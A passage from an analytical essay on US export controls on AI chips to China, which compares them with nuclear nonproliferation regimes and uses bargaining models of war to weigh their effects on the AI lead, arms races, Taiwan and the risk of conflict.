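Estimates in percentages sound much more dramatic. According to The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026), the gap between the best American and Chinese models had fallen to 2.7 percent, although private investment in AI was 23 times larger in the United States. ChinaTechNews.com's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports Bloomberg Intelligence's estimate that the gap was 6 percent in June, down from an average of 10 to 15 percent over the previous year. By October, the state newspaper China Daily put the gap at around 3 percent in *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026).

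The gap between two models' test scores can shrink while the delay between them stays the same. If a Chinese model is always six months behind, and the American score on a new test rises from 40 to 60 percent in six months, the Chinese model trails by 20 points. Once scores are near the maximum, the American score might rise only from 95 to 97 percent in six months, which leaves a gap of two points. Months are therefore the better measure of a lead, though they also depend on the choice of tests. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* notes that CAISI sees the gap widening while independent measures show it roughly constant.

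The gap also varies by task. Kimi K3, which the Chinese developer Moonshot released in July 2026, beat the best public models from Anthropic and OpenAI at building the visible parts of websites, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). The Decoder reports that it was well behind at writing software exploits. Cyber operations are among the main military reasons for the controls, so the average gap may understate the lead that American officials care about most.

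The gap in computing power is much larger than the gap in models. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Konstantin Pilz and colleagues, 2025) found that the United States had about 75 percent of the computing power of known large AI clusters and China about 15 percent, though its data missed most of the world's clusters. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) estimated that controlled Nvidia chips outperformed uncontrolled ones by a factor of 23.6, which recent changes to the American rules could reduce to 3.54. It also found that the speed of 16-bit arithmetic doubles every 1.43 years. At that rate, a factor of 23.6 is about six and a half years of progress, and a factor of 3.54 is about two and a half.

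A lead of several years in chips has therefore come with a lead of only several months in models. One reason is that computing power is only one ingredient in a model's performance. In Epoch AI's data, DeepSeek's R1 and the American company xAI's Grok 3, both from early 2025, have almost the same score, though Epoch estimates that Grok 3 took nearly ninety times as much computation to train. R1 has some advantage in this comparison because it reasons at length before it answers and the listed version of Grok 3 does not, but that probably doesn't account for such a large difference in computation. The other reason is that Chinese developers have had more computing power than the rules were meant to allow.

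### Smuggled and rented chips

Estimates of chip smuggling vary widely. The Center for a New American Security estimated in 2025 that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. Lind and Mastanduno cite press reports that $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips were smuggled during the second Trump administration, which would be tens of thousands of chips at around $30,000 each. They also quote officials who say that a Chinese or Russian buyer can set up a shell company in days, while uncovering it may take years.

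The Megaspeed affair shows how hard it is to follow chips after a sale. Bloomberg's *Nvidia's Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026) recounts that Huang founded Megaspeed, a company that rents out computing power, in 2023, and that it became Nvidia's largest customer in Southeast Asia. It has its headquarters in Singapore. According to EconoTimes' *Nvidia CEO Says Megaspeed Ties Were Routine After China Intelligence Report* (2026), the New York Times reported that a Megaspeed affiliate had bought at least $4.8 billion of equipment. Nvidia says it cut Megaspeed off in 2025, but Stanciuc (2026), in *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban*, relays Bloomberg's finding of later imports. (The "ban" in that title was Nvidia's own decision, not a government order.)

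In November 2026 the Commerce Department put Megaspeed and six affiliates on the Entity List over concerns that advanced chips were being diverted to China (Shilov, 2026, *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips*). Days later, Bloomberg found chips in China. In *Nvidia Blackwell chips turn up at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026), The Business Times reports that a Chinese firm's loan filings offered a Blackwell server rack, identified by serial number, as collateral for 96 million yuan (about $14 million). The rack was in a Shanghai data centre with ties to Megaspeed. A second firm had described another Blackwell server there in papers for a different loan. Nvidia's chief executive had once said such systems were too big to smuggle, since a rack holds 72 chips and can weigh over 1,500 kilograms.

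The filings prove that banned hardware reached Shanghai and that its owners felt safe enough to borrow against it. They do not show that Megaspeed sent it, and a few racks are little compared with Megaspeed's billions of dollars of purchases. If most of Megaspeed's chips stayed in Southeast Asia, the more important question is who was using them.

Renting was often legal before the November 2026 rule. The American government had chosen to leave this route open, so its use is weak evidence of whether officials can enforce a control. But because the route was open, the seven-month gap is the result of a partial embargo, and nobody knows how large it would be under a complete one.

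Chinese developers also use distillation, which means training their own models on the answers of more capable American ones. Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026) reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents and found increasingly sophisticated use of the method. Chip controls do not stop distillation, which lets a developer benefit from computation that someone else has already done.

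### Whether the controls bind or speed substitution

The most direct evidence that the chip controls matter comes from people familiar with the Chinese developers' plans. Moonshot usually releases a major model every six months, but according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), it would expect to take a year or longer if it lost its rented computing abroad. Another developer, Z.AI, missed its planned November 2026 release of its flagship GLM-5.5, and the new rule could delay it until 2027. These are forecasts from anonymous sources, but they are better evidence than any benchmark of what would have happened otherwise. The rental market also suggests that the controls matter. In November, some Asian data centres were looking for American customers to replace Chinese ones, and the price of renting one of Nvidia's best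 chips fell by 7 percent.

One source attributed Z.AI's delay partly to better safeguards against distillation, which American companies had introduced themselves, so the delay is less clear evidence that government controls worked. The rule on rented chips and the crackdown on distillation came at about the same time, so if the gap widens in 2027, it will be difficult to tell which one caused it.

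China's own output is the other constraint. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. BIS later approved the sale of more than four times that number of American chips to China. Tao (2026) reports in *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives*, an article in the state-run Global Times, that SMIC, China's largest chipmaker, raised its monthly capacity from 1.02 million to 1.12 million wafers in a year. That figure covers chips of every kind, so it is a poor measure of AI chip output. An industry analyst quoted in the same article said that advanced lithography machines, which print the circuits, remained a bottleneck and that the gap with the best American models could last for some time.

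The case that controls push China to develop substitutes is also strong. Without the best lithography machines, SMIC used older ones to make advanced chips, including one for a Huawei phone that shocked Washington in 2023. This method produces fewer usable chips, but Lind and Mastanduno expect that to improve. They describe a Huawei centre for developing chipmaking equipment with 30,000 employees, many of them recruited from leading foreign suppliers. They suspect that the controls may speed up China's technological development in the long run. Tao quotes an analyst who expects Nvidia's halt in sales to hasten the move to domestic chips for running finished models, a task these chips already do reasonably well.

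China would have pursued some of its chip development without the export controls. It set up its main national chip investment fund in 2014, eight years before the October 2022 rules, so not all of its progress since 2022 is due to the controls. They do seem to have given domestic suppliers a guaranteed market.

The two readings mostly describe different periods. For the next year or two, Chinese developers cannot replace the computing power they lose, which could plausibly delay their largest models by several months. Over ten years, the controls may well lead China to build a chip industry faster than it otherwise would have. Someone who thinks the next few years of AI matter far more than the following ten could accept both readings and still favour the controls.

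### Denying nuclear supplies

About thirty states have explored nuclear weapons, though scholars' counts differ. Roughly two-thirds of them never built any. Ten did, and nine still have them, since South Africa dismantled its own. Controls cannot explain all the cases in which states stopped before building a weapon. Sweden, for example, gave up its plans before the Nuclear Suppliers Group existed.

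R. Scott Kemp, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, doubts that withholding technology can stop a state that wants a bomb. In *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (2014), he argues that a country with modest engineering skills can build simple centrifuges without imports. The Austrian engineer Gernot Zippe, who had worked on centrifuges as a prisoner in the Soviet Union, rebuilt the design with a small team at the University of Virginia between 1958 and 1960. Controls aimed at advanced machines and special alloys do not restrict such a simple design. Kemp therefore thinks policy has to focus mainly on influencing whether governments want nuclear weapons.

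But most governments that wanted centrifuges tried to buy them. Pakistan, Iraq, Iran and Libya all looked for designs or parts abroad. Libya ordered enough centrifuges for a whole plant from the network run by the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan, and had still not enriched any uranium when it gave up the programme in 2003. If Kemp is right that these states could have built simple machines themselves, they evidently thought buying would be quicker or safer, and blocking the purchases takes that advantage away.

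In *Frustration and Delay* (2019), the political scientist Lisa Langdon Koch accepts that supply controls often fail to stop a determined state, but argues that they push programmes onto slower and more expensive routes. Iraq's programme in the 1980s seems to fit this pattern. Iraq put much of its effort into electromagnetic separation because the equipment was easier to make at home and attracted less notice, although the United States had abandoned the method after the Second World War as too inefficient. Iraq had not made enough enriched uranium for a bomb when the Gulf War interrupted the work in 1991.

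Nuclear weapons programmes have become slower. In *Botching the Bomb* (2012), Jacques Hymans found that all seven countries that launched a dedicated weapons project before 1970 succeeded, in about seven years on average. Of the ten that launched one afterwards, only three had succeeded, and they took about 17 years. The slowdown coincides with the treaty and the suppliers' group, as Koch's argument would predict, but Hymans blames bad management. Many of the later projects belonged to dictators who interfered with their scientists and rewarded loyalty over results.

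Much as in the dispute about the Soviet Union, the two main explanations are internal dysfunction and denial. They may also reinforce each other, because a badly run programme depends more on buying finished equipment and so suffers more when nobody will sell.

### Sanctions and states that never start

Nicholas Miller argues in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014) that the threat of sanctions has deterred states from starting nuclear weapons programmes. The record of sanctions seems poor when it leaves out those states and counts only cases such as Pakistan and North Korea, which both got the bomb despite American sanctions. American laws of the late 1970s made the threat credible. From then on, governments that depended on the United States for trade or protection did not seek a bomb because they could expect to lose a great deal by doing so. Those that went ahead were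 mostly isolated regimes with little to lose, and sanctions rarely stopped them.

Counting only the sanctions that were imposed can understate how well sanctions work, because it leaves out the governments deterred by the threat of them. Suppose that twenty governments want nuclear weapons. The threat of sanctions deters fifteen, and sanctions stop one of the five that start programmes. The policy has then kept sixteen of the twenty from getting nuclear weapons, although the sanctions imposed succeeded in only one case out of five.

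Miller supports the argument with statistics on countries from 1950 to 2000 and with the cases of South Korea and Taiwan, which gave up nuclear weapons programmes under American pressure in the 1970s. The argument's weakness is that deterrence is hard to observe. A government that never started a programme may have feared sanctions, trusted an American security guarantee, or never wanted nuclear weapons at all. The two cases help with this problem because officials in both countries clearly did want them. Because Miller's finding is about threats, it would hold even if Kemp were right that denying equipment is useless.

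Similar selection effects bias the evidence on supplies. Exporters are most likely to refuse the buyers they suspect, who are also the most determined, so denial looks less effective than it is. Another effect makes denial look more effective. Countries that received sensitive nuclear help from abroad have built bombs more often than those that did not, but a government that seeks such help probably wants the bomb already. Selection also makes frontier controls look more effective than they are. Officials choose to control technologies in which their own country leads and the rival depends on imports, so a lead is likely to appear in the data whether or not the control adds to it.

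### What time does to each kind of control

Frontier controls tend to weaken over time, as the rival learns to make what it used to buy and allies grow tired of losing sales. When the United States applied its sanctions to European firms working on a Soviet gas pipeline in the early 1980s, European governments told the firms to ignore the sanctions and carry out their contracts. Trade with the Soviet bloc was then at most 10 percent of the CoCom countries' total, according to Lind and Mastanduno. China is now the largest trading partner of Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, so allies have a much stronger reason to tire of controls this time. Foreign firms can also redesign their products to avoid American parts. After the United States tightened its controls on satellites, American companies' share of the world market fell from 63 percent in 1998 to 41 percent in 2005.

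Nonproliferation controls can become stronger because the states they bind may come to support them. South Africa joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991, Argentina in 1995 and Brazil in 1998. All three also became members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which has grown from seven members to 48. Each new exporter that joins leaves buyers with one fewer supplier outside the group, and a government has less reason to want nuclear weapons when a neighbour commits to not having them. CoCom could never gain strength in this way because its purpose was to keep the Soviet Union behind, which the Soviet Union had no reason to support.

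The spread of technical knowledge, however, weakens controls on nuclear weapons more than controls on advanced chips. The requirements of a simple bomb do not change, so anything a would-be nuclear state learns brings it permanently closer, and the spread of centrifuge designs has made supply controls less effective than they were in the 1970s. Chips keep advancing, so a Chinese firm that learns to make the chip of 2022 still has to learn to make the chip of 2026. Soviet engineers similarly kept finishing copies of chips that were already out of date.

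To last, a nonproliferation control probably has to rely on states' commitment not to build weapons rather than on the scarcity of the technology, and North Korea's withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 shows that commitment can fail too. But delaying the spread of weapons can be worth more than delaying a rival at the technological frontier for the same amount of time. South Korea's government changed its mind while it still lacked a reprocessing plant, and the delay became permanent. A rival major power that is a year behind in chips has no such reason to stop trying to catch up.

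## What controls on a rival do to arms races and the risk of war

A control can lengthen the American lead in AI and still leave the United States less safe if China responds by arming faster or by going to war before it falls further behind. The effect on safety therefore depends on how a rival acts when it expects to fall behind, which benchmark gaps and smuggling estimates don't measure.

### How the target reads denial

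American officials describe the chip rules as protection against what China might do with the chips. Chinese officials cannot confirm that motive. A lead in AI could help the United States defend its own networks or break into China's, and a promise of restraint from today's officials would not bind the next administration. A cautious planner in Beijing will allow for the worse possibility and spend more on chips and weapons. American officials may then take the spending as proof that they were right to worry, and tighten the rules.

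Withholding technology from a rival can sharpen the security dilemma. A government that builds battleships adds to its own strength and can say that it only wants to protect itself, but that claim is harder to make when it is holding down a rival's strength.

In March 2023, five months after the first chip rules, Xi Jinping accused Western countries led by the United States of "containment, encirclement and suppression" of China. Chinese leaders had suspected this for decades, so the speech is weak evidence that the rules changed anyone's mind. The third national chip fund, which China set up in May 2024 with about $47 billion, is better evidence because it was roughly as large as the first two combined.

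Three years before the rules, Leung, Fischer and Dafoe (2019) warned in *Export Controls in the Age of AI* that controls could increase hostility and would force other countries to develop at home what they had been buying. They made a partial exception for the equipment and expertise behind AI chips, in which a few democracies still led.

A country that depends on imported chips has a reason to avoid war with the supplier, because it would lose the chips. The political scientist Dale Copeland argues that trade restrains a state only while the state expects the trade to continue. If he is right, a control can remove this restraint, first by ending the country's expectation of future trade and later by ending its dependence as it becomes self-sufficient.

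The chip controls seem to have made little difference to nuclear forces. The US Defense Department's estimate of China's stockpile rose from the low 200s in 2020 to more than 600 warheads in 2024. Researchers found China's new missile silos in satellite images in 2021, before the controls began, so the controls did not start the build-up. They are unlikely to have slowed it either, because warheads and silos don't need leading-edge chips.

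### China's rare-earth controls

China has chokepoints of its own. It refines more than 90 percent of the world's rare earths, a group of 17 metals used in magnets for electric cars, wind turbines and missiles. On December 3, 2024, the day after the United States extended its controls to high-bandwidth memory, China's commerce ministry said it would generally prohibit exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, which chipmakers and arms makers use. It also barred exports of dual-use goods to American military users.

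In April 2025, during a tariff dispute, China began requiring licences for seven rare earths. In October, ten days after BIS extended its restrictions to affiliates of listed companies, China added five more elements. It also claimed authority over foreign-made products that contain Chinese rare earths, much as the United States does with foreign chips made using American technology, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026).

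After Trump and Xi met in South Korea that autumn, China paused the October measures for a year and the United States suspended its rule on affiliates. AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026) reports that the Chinese pause now runs to January 10, 2027. China has also suspended its ban on gallium and the other two metals until January 27, according to Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026). China still requires licences for the first seven elements and still bans sales to the American military.

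The retaliation got the United States to suspend a control for a year. It can also shorten the lead that the chip rules were meant to lengthen, since American missile makers need the magnets. But China introduced the April 2025 licence requirements in response to tariffs rather than frontier controls, and it might well have used its chokepoints in a trade war even if it had been free to buy every Nvidia chip.

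The effect on the risk of war has so far been better than it might look, because the United States and China each found that the other could do it serious harm, and they struck a truce. But both are now paying to reduce the dependence that made a truce attractive. In July 2025 the US Defense Department agreed to become the largest shareholder in MP Materials, which runs the main American rare-earth mine, and guaranteed the company a minimum price for its rare earths. China is likewise paying to build up its own chip industry. Once the two countries can manage without each other, they will lose this reason for restraint.

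### Whether a lead buys caution

A government that is anxious about its lead may drop safety rules to keep it, which *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) calls the "Regulation Sacrifice". In May 2025 the US House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. Its supporters warned that the country would otherwise lose the race to China, but it did not become law. Abiri objects that a country that makes this trade gives up lasting safeguards for an advantage that disappears within months, and cites a fall in the performance gap from nine to two percent in thirteen months. The gap has been steadier when measured in time, but seven months is still a short lead to gain by dismantling oversight that could take years to rebuild.

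The opposite argument is that a longer lead makes such sacrifices unnecessary. In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote that a "healthy lead" would let the United States use part of that lead to make advanced AI safe, and then bargain with China from a position of strength.

Formal models give some support to the idea that races are more dangerous when competitors are closely matched. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman model a race in which each team chooses how much care to take. Taking care slows a team down, and the fastest team wins. When the teams know one another's abilities, the leader takes more care the further ahead it is. Hatz's (2025) review, *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, describes another model, by Stafford and colleagues, in which closely matched competitors are also especially dangerous.

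But the healthy-lead argument requires a leader that is willing to let its lead shrink. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) points out that Aschenbrenner assumes an American government that wants a safety regime, whereas the Trump administration has announced that it seeks global dominance in AI and has shown little concern for whether very advanced AI would do what people intend. A government that wants the largest possible lead will not willingly give any of it up, so the argument fits a policy of holding a fixed gap much better.

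The failure of the Baruch Plan, an American proposal for international control of nuclear weapons, counts against the claim about bargaining power. A large lead may give a government more to offer, but it also makes the offer harder for a rival to trust. The United States was never further ahead in nuclear weapons than in 1946, when the Soviet Union rejected the plan. Boudreaux and colleagues, whose study Hatz summarises, conclude that Soviet leaders saw it as an attempt to lock in American dominance. In their account, the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 became possible only after both superpowers were vulnerable.

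### What each side can see

Controls give both sides reasons for secrecy. Chinese companies, for instance, don't publicize the restricted chips they have obtained. Controls also leave American companies with fewer customers and staff in China, so they learn less about the industry there. Huawei's 2023 phone, for example, surprised Washington. AI is already hard to measure because analysts can't count it in satellite images as they do missile silos.

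Mistakes about relative strength can cause wars. Fearon (1995) argues in *Rationalist explanations for war* that because fighting causes losses on both sides, there should almost always be a settlement that both prefer to war. One reason they may fail to reach it is that each has private information about its strength and a motive to misrepresent it. Suppose two states dispute something worth 1, a war would inflict losses of 0.05 on each, and each believes it has a 60 percent chance of winning. Neither will accept less than 0.55, so no division can satisfy both. If both knew that the true odds were even, each would accept as little as 0.45.

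Knowing less about a rival can reduce some risks. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* argues that a government that can't tell how far a rival's AI programme has got will find it hard to say when an attack would be justified. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman also find that teams take more risks when they know more about one another's abilities, because a team that knows it is slightly behind has a strong reason to cut corners. Secrecy seems to make a planned attack less likely but overconfidence in a crisis more likely.

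### The case that a lead keeps the peace

Ford (2020), in *Strategic Stability and the Global Race for Technology Leadership*, makes the best case within the theory of strategic stability for denying technology to a rival. Ford, who was then in office, defines stability as a situation in which no major power can improve its position by using force directly against another. In Ford's account, China's leaders want to displace the United States and expect new military technology to make this possible, as industrial technology let Britain defeat the Qing empire in the nineteenth century. A state with such an edge might coerce its neighbours while its nuclear weapons kept others from interfering. In an extreme case, it might disable a rival's nuclear forces by attacking their command systems. Ford therefore wants the United States and its partners to deny China the technology before it gains such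 an edge.

This supports keeping China from getting ahead, but it gives much less support to keeping China as far behind as possible. An American edge that could disable Chinese nuclear forces would be just as dangerous to stability as a Chinese edge over the United States. Ford answers that the United States is satisfied with the present order and China is not. But the Chinese government could feel safe only if it believed this too, and nothing suggests that it does.

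The closest historical test is the Soviet Union, a nuclear power that fell behind during a long technology embargo. In 1983 Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov, the chief of the Soviet general staff, told an American journalist that his country could not catch up in modern weapons without an economic revolution. Later that decade Mikhail Gorbachev accepted deep arms cuts. The political scientists Stephen Brooks and William Wohlforth attribute much of that decision to economic and technological decline, which suggests that falling behind can lead a rival to stop racing.

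But the years before that were frightening. In 1981 the KGB began a worldwide operation to watch for signs of an American nuclear first strike, partly because Soviet leaders feared new American weapons. Some Soviet officers seem to have suspected that Able Archer, a NATO exercise in November 1983, was cover for a real attack, although historians disagree about how dangerous the moment was. The embargo was only one cause of the Soviet lag, and a minor one if Lind and Mastanduno are right. Still, the case suggests that a rival may become more dangerous before it gives up.

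### When a shift in power leads to war

In Fearon's other explanation, war can happen even if neither side makes a mistake. A state that is growing stronger may be unable to promise credibly that it won't exploit its strength later, so a state that is growing weaker may fight now. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) gives the general rule that peaceful bargaining breaks down when one period's shift in power is larger than what the two sides save by not fighting.

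Suppose two states divide a good worth 1 in every period, and each values the next period at d times the present one. If d is 0.9, the whole stream is worth 1/(1 − 0.9), or 10. The winner of a war takes the whole stream, and each side loses 0.5 once from the fighting. These numbers are illustrative, and nobody knows the real ones.

In this example, winning a war is worth 10 and fighting takes 0.5 from each side. The leading state would win today with probability 0.6, so fighting now is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.5, or 5.5. Next period its chance of winning will drop to 0.4. The rival could then get 5.5 by fighting and will accept nothing less, which leaves the leader 4.5. With future gains discounted by 10 percent per period, that is worth 4.05 today. Even if the rival concedes everything until then, which adds 1, peace is worth only 5.05 to the leader, so it attacks now to get 5.5.

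In general, a state that would win now with probability p, and expects that to fall by D, prefers war if

dD/(1 − d) > 1 − p + own cost + d × opponent's cost

The left side is what the leader loses in later periods because it has grown weaker. On the right, 1 − p is the most the rival could add to the leader's present expected share for one period. The last term is there because the rival will give up something later to avoid its own cost of war. With the numbers above, the leader attacks if D exceeds 0.15.

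A control that slows the rival's rise can remove this motive. If the leader's chance falls from 0.6 to 0.4 over two periods instead of one, peace is worth about 5.55 to it, slightly more than war. The two states still end up in the same positions, so a frontier control can make war less likely even if it only delays the rival.

The same condition applies to the target. Its probability of winning a war today is 0.4, and it attacks if it expects that probability to fall by more than about 0.17 in one period. A control that turns the target's rise into a steep decline can therefore create a motive to attack. In this example, the control is safe only if the target's probability of winning neither rises by more than 0.15 nor falls by more than about 0.17 in a period. A government that aims at a fixed gap is more likely to stay within those limits than one that always wants a wider gap, although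 military power depends on much besides chips.

Unlike its own decline, the leader caused the target's and could end it by lifting the control, so the two states ought to be able to make a deal. But the target has to believe that the leader won't reimpose the control, and the American reversals over the H20 give it little reason to believe that.

Nuclear weapons make war far more destructive. If each side would lose 5 from war instead of 0.5, the target attacks only if D is greater than about 1.1, which is impossible because a probability of 0.4 can't fall by more than 0.4. The model therefore gives a motive for deliberate war between the United States and China only if leaders expect to lose something far more valuable than the usual objects of dispute, or believe that they can keep the war small.

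### Japan and the oil embargo

Japan in 1941 is the usual warning about pushing a target into decline. Japanese forces moved into southern Indochina in July, and the United States froze Japan's assets and stopped selling it oil. Japan had been buying about four-fifths of its oil from the United States and had stocks for perhaps two years. In October the navy's chief of staff, Nagano Osami, told his colleagues that the fleet was burning 400 tons of oil an hour and that they had to decide quickly. Japan attacked Pearl Harbor on December 7.

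Japan's decision to attack may have been rational even though it was much weaker than the United States. *An Economic Theory of War* (Monteiro and Debs 2018) puts Japan's economy at 23 percent of the American one in 1940. In the model above, a state with a 20 percent chance of winning attacks only if it expects to lose almost all of that chance in one period. Japan's situation was close to this, since a navy without oil soon can't fight.

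Monteiro and Debs think the standard model is incomplete because it implies that a rising state should wait, yet Japan had been rising before it attacked the United States, from an economy 15 percent the size of America's in 1929. They argue that a dominant state can limit a weaker state's economic gains and can't credibly promise not to. Suppose an investment that costs 1 would return 2, but the weaker state expects to keep only a quarter of the return. It doesn't invest, and the gain of 1 is lost in every period. In their theory, war breaks out when the gains lost this way in peacetime are larger than the losses from fighting. This theory is more worrying for controls on frontier technology than the standard model, because a target could have a motive for war even while it was growing.

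The embargo was not the only cause. On July 2, before the embargo, the Japanese cabinet decided to advance south for oil and other resources, and Prime Minister Konoye said that the possibility of war with Britain and the United States would not deter Japan. Other scholars blame Japanese overconfidence. Continuing to sell oil was not clearly safer either. American officials feared that Japan would attack the Soviet Union, which Germany had just invaded, and the oil would have fuelled whatever Japan did next.

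Under the embargo, Japan could still apply to buy some oil, but American officials did not release the money to pay for it. Historians disagree about whether Roosevelt intended a complete cut-off. An official who applies licensing rules more strictly than the president meant can change what the other side thinks the policy is.

A chip embargo is a weaker weapon than an oil embargo. Armed forces burn oil every day and must replace it, whereas the chips China already owns will keep working for years. China also makes some chips itself, and its economy is far larger relative to America's than Japan's was. It is not fighting a war of conquest, as Japan was, and both China and the United States have nuclear weapons. The parallel would become much closer if Chinese leaders came to think that computing power would soon decide who wins wars, as oil did in 1941.

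### Chips and Taiwan

Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes around 90 percent of the world's most advanced chips, including Nvidia's, in Taiwan, which China claims as its own. People have long called the industry Taiwan's "silicon shield" because, in theory, China would not attack the source of chips it needs. Denying China those chips may weaken this deterrent, since China would have less to lose by attacking. TSMC stopped supplying Huawei in 2020, and in November 2024 it stopped making advanced AI chips for other Chinese designers.

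If Chinese developers can't get the best Taiwanese chips, destroying Taiwan's chip factories would hurt the United States more than China and would wipe out much of the American lead. In the bargaining model, a state may fight to settle a dispute before power shifts, but a war over Taiwan could also stop the shift. For this reason, the technology analyst Ben Thompson has argued that the United States should let Chinese companies buy chips made in Taiwan and restrict chipmaking equipment instead.

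Those who think denial makes an attack on Taiwan less likely argue that chips can improve the drones, targeting and surveillance that an invasion would use, and that a weaker Chinese military is less likely to invade. China would not gain working chip factories by invading, either. Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, said in 2022 that an invasion would leave them inoperable, because they depend on constant contact with foreign suppliers. China also still has a reason not to attack because it relies on TSMC for other chips, including the advanced processor that Xiaomi put in its phones in 2025.

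Both arguments can be right about different products. Withholding chips for military systems reduces what China could do in a war, while selling it ordinary advanced chips gives it a supply it could lose by starting one. A complete cut-off would be the worst policy for preserving this deterrent, because the United States could no longer threaten to stop sales.

Rendall and colleagues expect an AI race to worsen tensions over Taiwan and make a crisis there more likely to lead to war. There is little evidence for this so far. China has not attacked in the four years since the first chip rules, and its large exercises around the island have mostly followed political events, such as the visit of Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the US House of Representatives, in August 2022 and the inauguration of President Lai Ching-te in May 2024. China's claim to Taiwan is also much older than its interest in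 chips. Denying China chips probably makes little difference to the odds of war today, but it could matter a great deal if Chinese leaders believed that Taiwan's chip factories were about to give the United States a permanent advantage.

### Racing towards superintelligence

Some researchers expect that advantage to come from superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly everything. The first country to build it might gain what they call a decisive strategic advantage, the ability to get its way everywhere and keep that position. In the bargaining model, this would be a very large D that arrived very fast.

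Rendall and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that fear of superintelligence would cause a preventive war. Leaders may dismiss it as science fiction. An attack might not eliminate the rival's programme. Both leading countries have nuclear weapons, and it is hard to imagine either going to war over data centres that appear harmless. But the United States accepted some risk of nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and a government might do so again if it could see that a rival's AI was rapidly improving itself.

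Estimates of the risk of war over advanced AI vary widely. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, place Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang at the high end and a group including Zachary Burdette of RAND, an American research institute, at the low end. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose deterring a race by threatening to sabotage AI projects. Burdette and Demelash, in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, set out what the risk depends on. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that the risk is significant and comes more from the commitment problem than from private information.

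Part of the disagreement is about technology. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), from Perry World House and RAND, collects papers on whether the greater danger comes from the uncertain period before human-level AI or from the race to reach it. In one, Fearon argues that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even against superintelligence. If that is right, no lead in AI would let one nuclear power disarm another, and the main motive for preventive war would rest on a mistaken belief, though leaders could still act on it.

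Patell and Guest ask how the United States could reassure rivals that it would not use such an advantage to destroy them as independent states. Public pledges are weak evidence of this, because a promise that requires a sacrifice today may look trivial to a country that AI has made vastly richer and stronger. The country's leaders may also be replaced, or may want different things once they can have them.

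But imperfect reassurance could still prevent an attack. A rival will be unsure whether a decisive advantage is possible, whether the United States will get it, and whether the United States would use it. The target in the bargaining example attacks if it expects its 40 percent chance of winning to fall by more than about 17 points. If it sees a one-in-four chance of losing all 40 points, the expected fall is 10 points and it holds off. If it sees a one-in-two chance, the expected fall is 20 points and it attacks. Lowering its estimate from one in two to one in four could therefore be enough.

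Frontier controls make it harder to signal restraint when officials announce that they want the largest possible lead. A government that wanted to send that signal might let its rival keep some access, accepting some disadvantage to itself. Sales of H200 chips to China could have been such a signal, but the American government takes a quarter of the revenue, which suggests that it allowed them for the money.

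Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, recommend that the United States put resilience first, so that it could withstand a rival's sudden advance, rather than try to win the race or slow it. A state that can survive falling behind has less to fear from it, which lowers D without taking anything from the other side. But resilience does not calm a rival that fears an American lead.

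### Whether AI competition is an arms race

Hatz finds broad agreement among scholars that competition in AI as a whole is not an arms race, although politicians talk about an AI arms race as an established fact. The scholars' main reason is that AI is a general-purpose technology rather than a weapon. Many of them accept that this competition could include an arms race in military uses. Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official, argues that military spending on AI is also far too small a part of defence budgets to fit the usual definition of an arms race.

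Other critics deny that the United States and China are both racing. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher, writes that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Some of these actors believe the story, and some are technology companies that benefit from it. Rendall and colleagues agree that China doesn't seem to be racing, at least in public. They also see less secrecy and control than in the nuclear arms race, and cite the H200 sales as a sign that even the United States has not been racing consistently.

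The critics are right that AI as a whole does not fit the definition of an arms race, because most investment in it is meant to serve customers, as with Chinese companies' shopping assistants, rather than to counter a rival's military. Cyber operations and autonomous weapons fit the definition better, although secrecy makes it hard to tell how much each side is responding to the other and how much it is using what has become possible.

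The term "arms race" is coming closest to being accurate for chips. The American rules were a response to Chinese military plans, China's chip funds and mineral controls were a response to the American rules, and the November 2026 limits on rented computing are a response to the ways Chinese developers got round the earlier rules. China's leaders need not believe in superintelligence for this to happen. Rendall and colleagues worry that American talk of a race could push China into one, but losing access to computing power gives China a reason to build more of its own whether or not it believes there is a race.

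## What nonproliferation controls do to stability

A ban on the spread of a weapon can prevent a regional arms race because it binds a state's neighbours too. But someone has to enforce the ban against states that seem to be breaking it, and governments have sometimes used that as a reason for war.

### Two neighbours without the bomb

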